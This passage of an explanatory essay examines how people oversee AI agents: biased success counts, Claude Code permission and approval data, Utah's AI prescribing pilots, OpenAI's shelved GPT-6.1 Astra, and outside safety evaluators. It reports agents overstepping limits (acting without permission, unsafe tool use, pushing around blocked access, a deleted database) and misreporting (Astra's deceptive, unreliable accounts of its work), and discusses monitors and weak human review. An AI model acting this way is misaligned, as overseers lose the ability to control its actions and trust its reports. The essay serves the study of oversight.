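An overseer can reach that mistaken 95 per cent by excusing failures. If the company's own agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and its overseer blames 16 of the 20 failures on unclear instructions and leaves them out of the count, its record becomes 80 out of 84, or 95 per cent. A rival's agent with the same 20 failures, all of them counted, would stay under review.

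Even if the excuse for a failure is true, an overseer can fairly discount the failure only if its cause is unlikely to recur. If future instructions will be just as unclear, the agent will go on failing at the same rate, and 80 per cent is the right figure to use. There is still little evidence that people make more excuses for an in-group machine, and in the shell game that Steain and colleagues ran, students apparently rated their own side's robot more harshly in some respects.

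Giving an agent credit for effort can lead an overseer to keep using one that should be dropped. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and the overseer counts ten of the failures as near-successes because the log shows so many attempts. The overseer then estimates the success rate at 80 per cent and keeps the agent under review, which loses 0.6 per task. The loss is small because a reviewer still catches most errors. Such credit does more harm near the upper threshold, above which the overseer stops reviewing the agent's work. If the agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time but the overseer's credit raises the estimate to 93, the overseer drops a review that was worth 3.2 per task.

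People put more blame on a robot that seemed not to try than on one that seemed unable to do the task, but they were about equally willing to let either try again. Perceived effort may therefore affect blame more than it affects whether people keep using an agent.

Overseers can also err in the opposite direction, by judging an agent too harshly after a visible error. An agent that succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks and then fails embarrassingly still has a 94 per cent success rate, which is above the threshold. An overseer who responds by bringing back review loses about 1.1 per task, while one who stops using the agent loses about 5.8. When an overseer is unsure how much an error means, bringing back review is usually the less harmful mistake.

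A single error sometimes justifies a harsh response. If an agent deletes a customer database, people learn that an error can cost far more than 60, which can change their decision even if the success rate is almost the same.

### What users do as they gain experience

People who work with coding agents make these choices many times a day, and the software records them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had told it not to. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by the time they had 750 sessions.

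Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue, so automatic approval may have risen partly because less satisfied users had stopped using it. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections,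 but 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same research found that, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, the example above implies that people should supervise them more closely. But approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and people may check the finished work instead.

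Independent data suggest that users remain fairly critical. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users of Claude Code interrupted it or objected to its response on 50.2 per cent of prompts. Objections were about as common among people who left all the coding to the agent. Most came after the agent had finished a turn, so users were often reacting to finished work.

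Approving an agent's actions one by one seems to be a weak form of review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That could be sensible if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

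With the costs in the example, review can be the best choice only if the reviewer catches at least 47 per cent of errors. Clicking "approve" without reading costs less than 4, but for a reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent, review would have to cost less than about 1.2 per task to be worthwhile at any success rate. An overseer who relies on such a reviewer is in practice choosing between letting the agent act alone and stopping it.

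*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a similar point about banks and other financial firms. If a person's approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. The paper proposes recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals. It also suggests inserting materially wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the resulting actions before they can do harm.

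Anthropic's experiment was much like this last test, but it is a limited guide to ordinary work. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a live database might be more careful than they were. The company also published the result while it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

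People may review an agent's work better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of requests for a single action. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so the figures don't prove that people catch more errors in plans. But an overseer with limited patience would probably do better by focusing on the plan and the result than on each step in between.

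### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is reducing physician review of an AI prescribing system in stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot, which Nolla Health began on October 5. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI chooses among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI then prescribes for another 400 patients on its own, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, physicians review at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

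Reviewing a prescription after it reaches the pharmacy can't prevent the first harm, but it can limit how long a patient uses the wrong cream, and it adds to the record of how well the AI performs. That may be a reasonable tradeoff here, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Less harmful errors justify less review at the same success rate.

The size of each stage limits what physicians can learn from it. If they find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent, since at that rate about one in 20 batches of 100 would contain none. If they find none in 500, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Monthly spot checks are weaker, since if 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random check of 100 has about a 35 per cent chance of missing them all.

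A count of patients guarantees that reviewers see a certain number of cases, but loosening review should also depend on what they find. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla sends the state monthly figures on patients served and their outcomes. These figures would be most useful if the state had decided beforehand which outcomes would bring back full review.

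An earlier pilot in Utah shows that an agent's success rate depends on how success is defined. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

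With the invented costs above, a success rate of 91 per cent would justify keeping the AI under review, and a rate of 97 per cent would justify letting it act alone. Neither figure is obviously the true rate. Doctors disagree, so some of the first physician's objections were probably mistaken. But the second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. A fairer check would also send the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

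### A harder-working model that OpenAI held back

Even a good measure of success may not settle whether to release an agent. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become more capable at complex tasks. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete.

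OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, although an overseer who looked for competence and effort would have liked the model. It could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a report that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

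Persistence can make an agent better or worse. Trying six ways to get around blocked access is admirable if a software bug caused the block, but dangerous if someone put it there on purpose.

Misleading reports also make an agent less valuable by making review less effective. Suppose an agent in the example succeeds 88 per cent of the time. If it reports honestly, it is worth about 3.4 per task under review. If its reports mislead the reviewer, who then catches 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, it is worth about 0.5 under review, and the overseer would do best to let it act alone, which is worth 1.6. An honest agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time would be worth 2.7 under review, so the overseer should prefer it to the more competent but misleading agent. These figures leave out the further risk that an agent acting outside its permitted scope makes a much costlier error.

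OpenAI also planned to find out what had caused the problems and refine the underlying model, rather than abandon it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to a new stage. A company can hold a model back at one stage and keep working on it at another.

### Money already spent

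A cost is sunk if nobody can recover it. Sunk costs shouldn't affect decisions about the future, but people often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it.

Suppose a company spent 50,000 building an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is worth 1.6 per task under review. A competitor's agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and would be worth 3.8. If switching costs 500, the company recovers that after about 227 tasks. The 500 matters because the company can still avoid spending it. The 50,000 is already spent, so it should not affect the decision. The manager who approved it may find that hard to accept, and can delay doing so by making excuses for the agent's failures. It will therefore often be hard to tell whether sunk cost or loyalty to the company's own agent is behind a decision to keep it.

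There seems to be little direct evidence of sunk-cost effects in decisions about AI agents. A simple test would be to randomly vary how much participants pay to set up an agent, show everyone the same record of successes and failures, and count how many keep it. If those who paid more were more likely to keep it, the agent's quality couldn't explain the difference.

Real decisions are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch after building GPT-6.1 Astra, so past spending doesn't always make a company continue, but OpenAI could still use much of that work in later models. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to HealthDay, the state kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list. Continuing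 may have been sensible, because physicians were still reviewing the AI's work and mostly agreed with it, though it might look like reluctance to reverse a decision.

Simple inertia is better documented. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule letting it run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. People may have had good reasons to grant these permissions, but anyone who later comes to doubt the agent has to remember and remove them.

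An agent can also change after people have agreed to use it. TechTarget describes a commentary on the Doctronic pilot by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford. She warns that once an organisation has adopted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. If that happens, the good record the overseer has for the agent applies to the earlier version.

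### Outside assessors

Outside evaluators have less reason to want a good result than a company testing its own model, which has launch dates to meet and money to recover. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

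OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

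Critics think OpenAI keeps too much control over the assessments. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

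An assessor who sees only what the company selects might find nothing wrong even with a flawed model, so a clean report is weak evidence that the model is sound. A critical report is still strong evidence of a problem, since the company had no reason to steer the assessor towards it. Such limited access can still be useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers found flaws that OpenAI says it has fixed, though they could publish only a summary.

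Outside assessors also have to decide how far to trust agents, and they can rely on them too much even if they have no loyalty to the company they are assessing. Researchers investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

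### Remedies for biased oversight

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit a favoured agent. In the example, an overseer might decide to drop review only if the agent gets at least 48 of 50 checked tasks right. An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would pass about once in 800 attempts. One with a true success rate of 95 per cent would pass only about 54 per cent of the time, so the rule will often prolong an unnecessary review, which is acceptable given the costs in this example.

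The overseer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a success and which failures to excuse, or the bias will again affect how they count the results. Someone who can exclude 16 failures afterwards by blaming unclear instructions can get a weak agent past almost any threshold.

Some organisations already use rules of this kind. Utah loosens review after a set number of patients, and OpenAI requires a safety review at each stage. In Claude Code's automatic mode, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. A rule like that applies in the same way even when the overseer is tired or has become attached to the agent. But no one seems to have tested whether overseers who set thresholds in advance make better decisions than those who don't.

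Hiding the agents' names has somewhat more support, at least for AI graders, because the name on a text can change how they judge it. A grader may still judge inaccurately if it recognises a model's style or shares its mistakes. Hiding names could plausibly help human overseers too, but this appears to be untested. Overseers may also need the name to learn, for example, which country will store the data. It would be sensible to grade the work without names, then reveal them before deciding which agent to use.

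Keeping separate records of ability and conduct would help with a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, where one improved while the other got worse. The ability record would list successes for each kind of task. The conduct record would list false reports, unauthorized actions and attempts to get around a check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already separates the two. It covers alignment in one chapter, including obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, and dangerous capabilities in another.

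People may be able to use two records well, since participants in the drone experiment seemed to keep capability and intention apart. But the students who worked with the robotic dog let its attentiveness make up for poor searching. Researchers could give some overseers a single score and others two records of the same agent, then compare how often each group lets the agent act alone, reviews it or stops using it.
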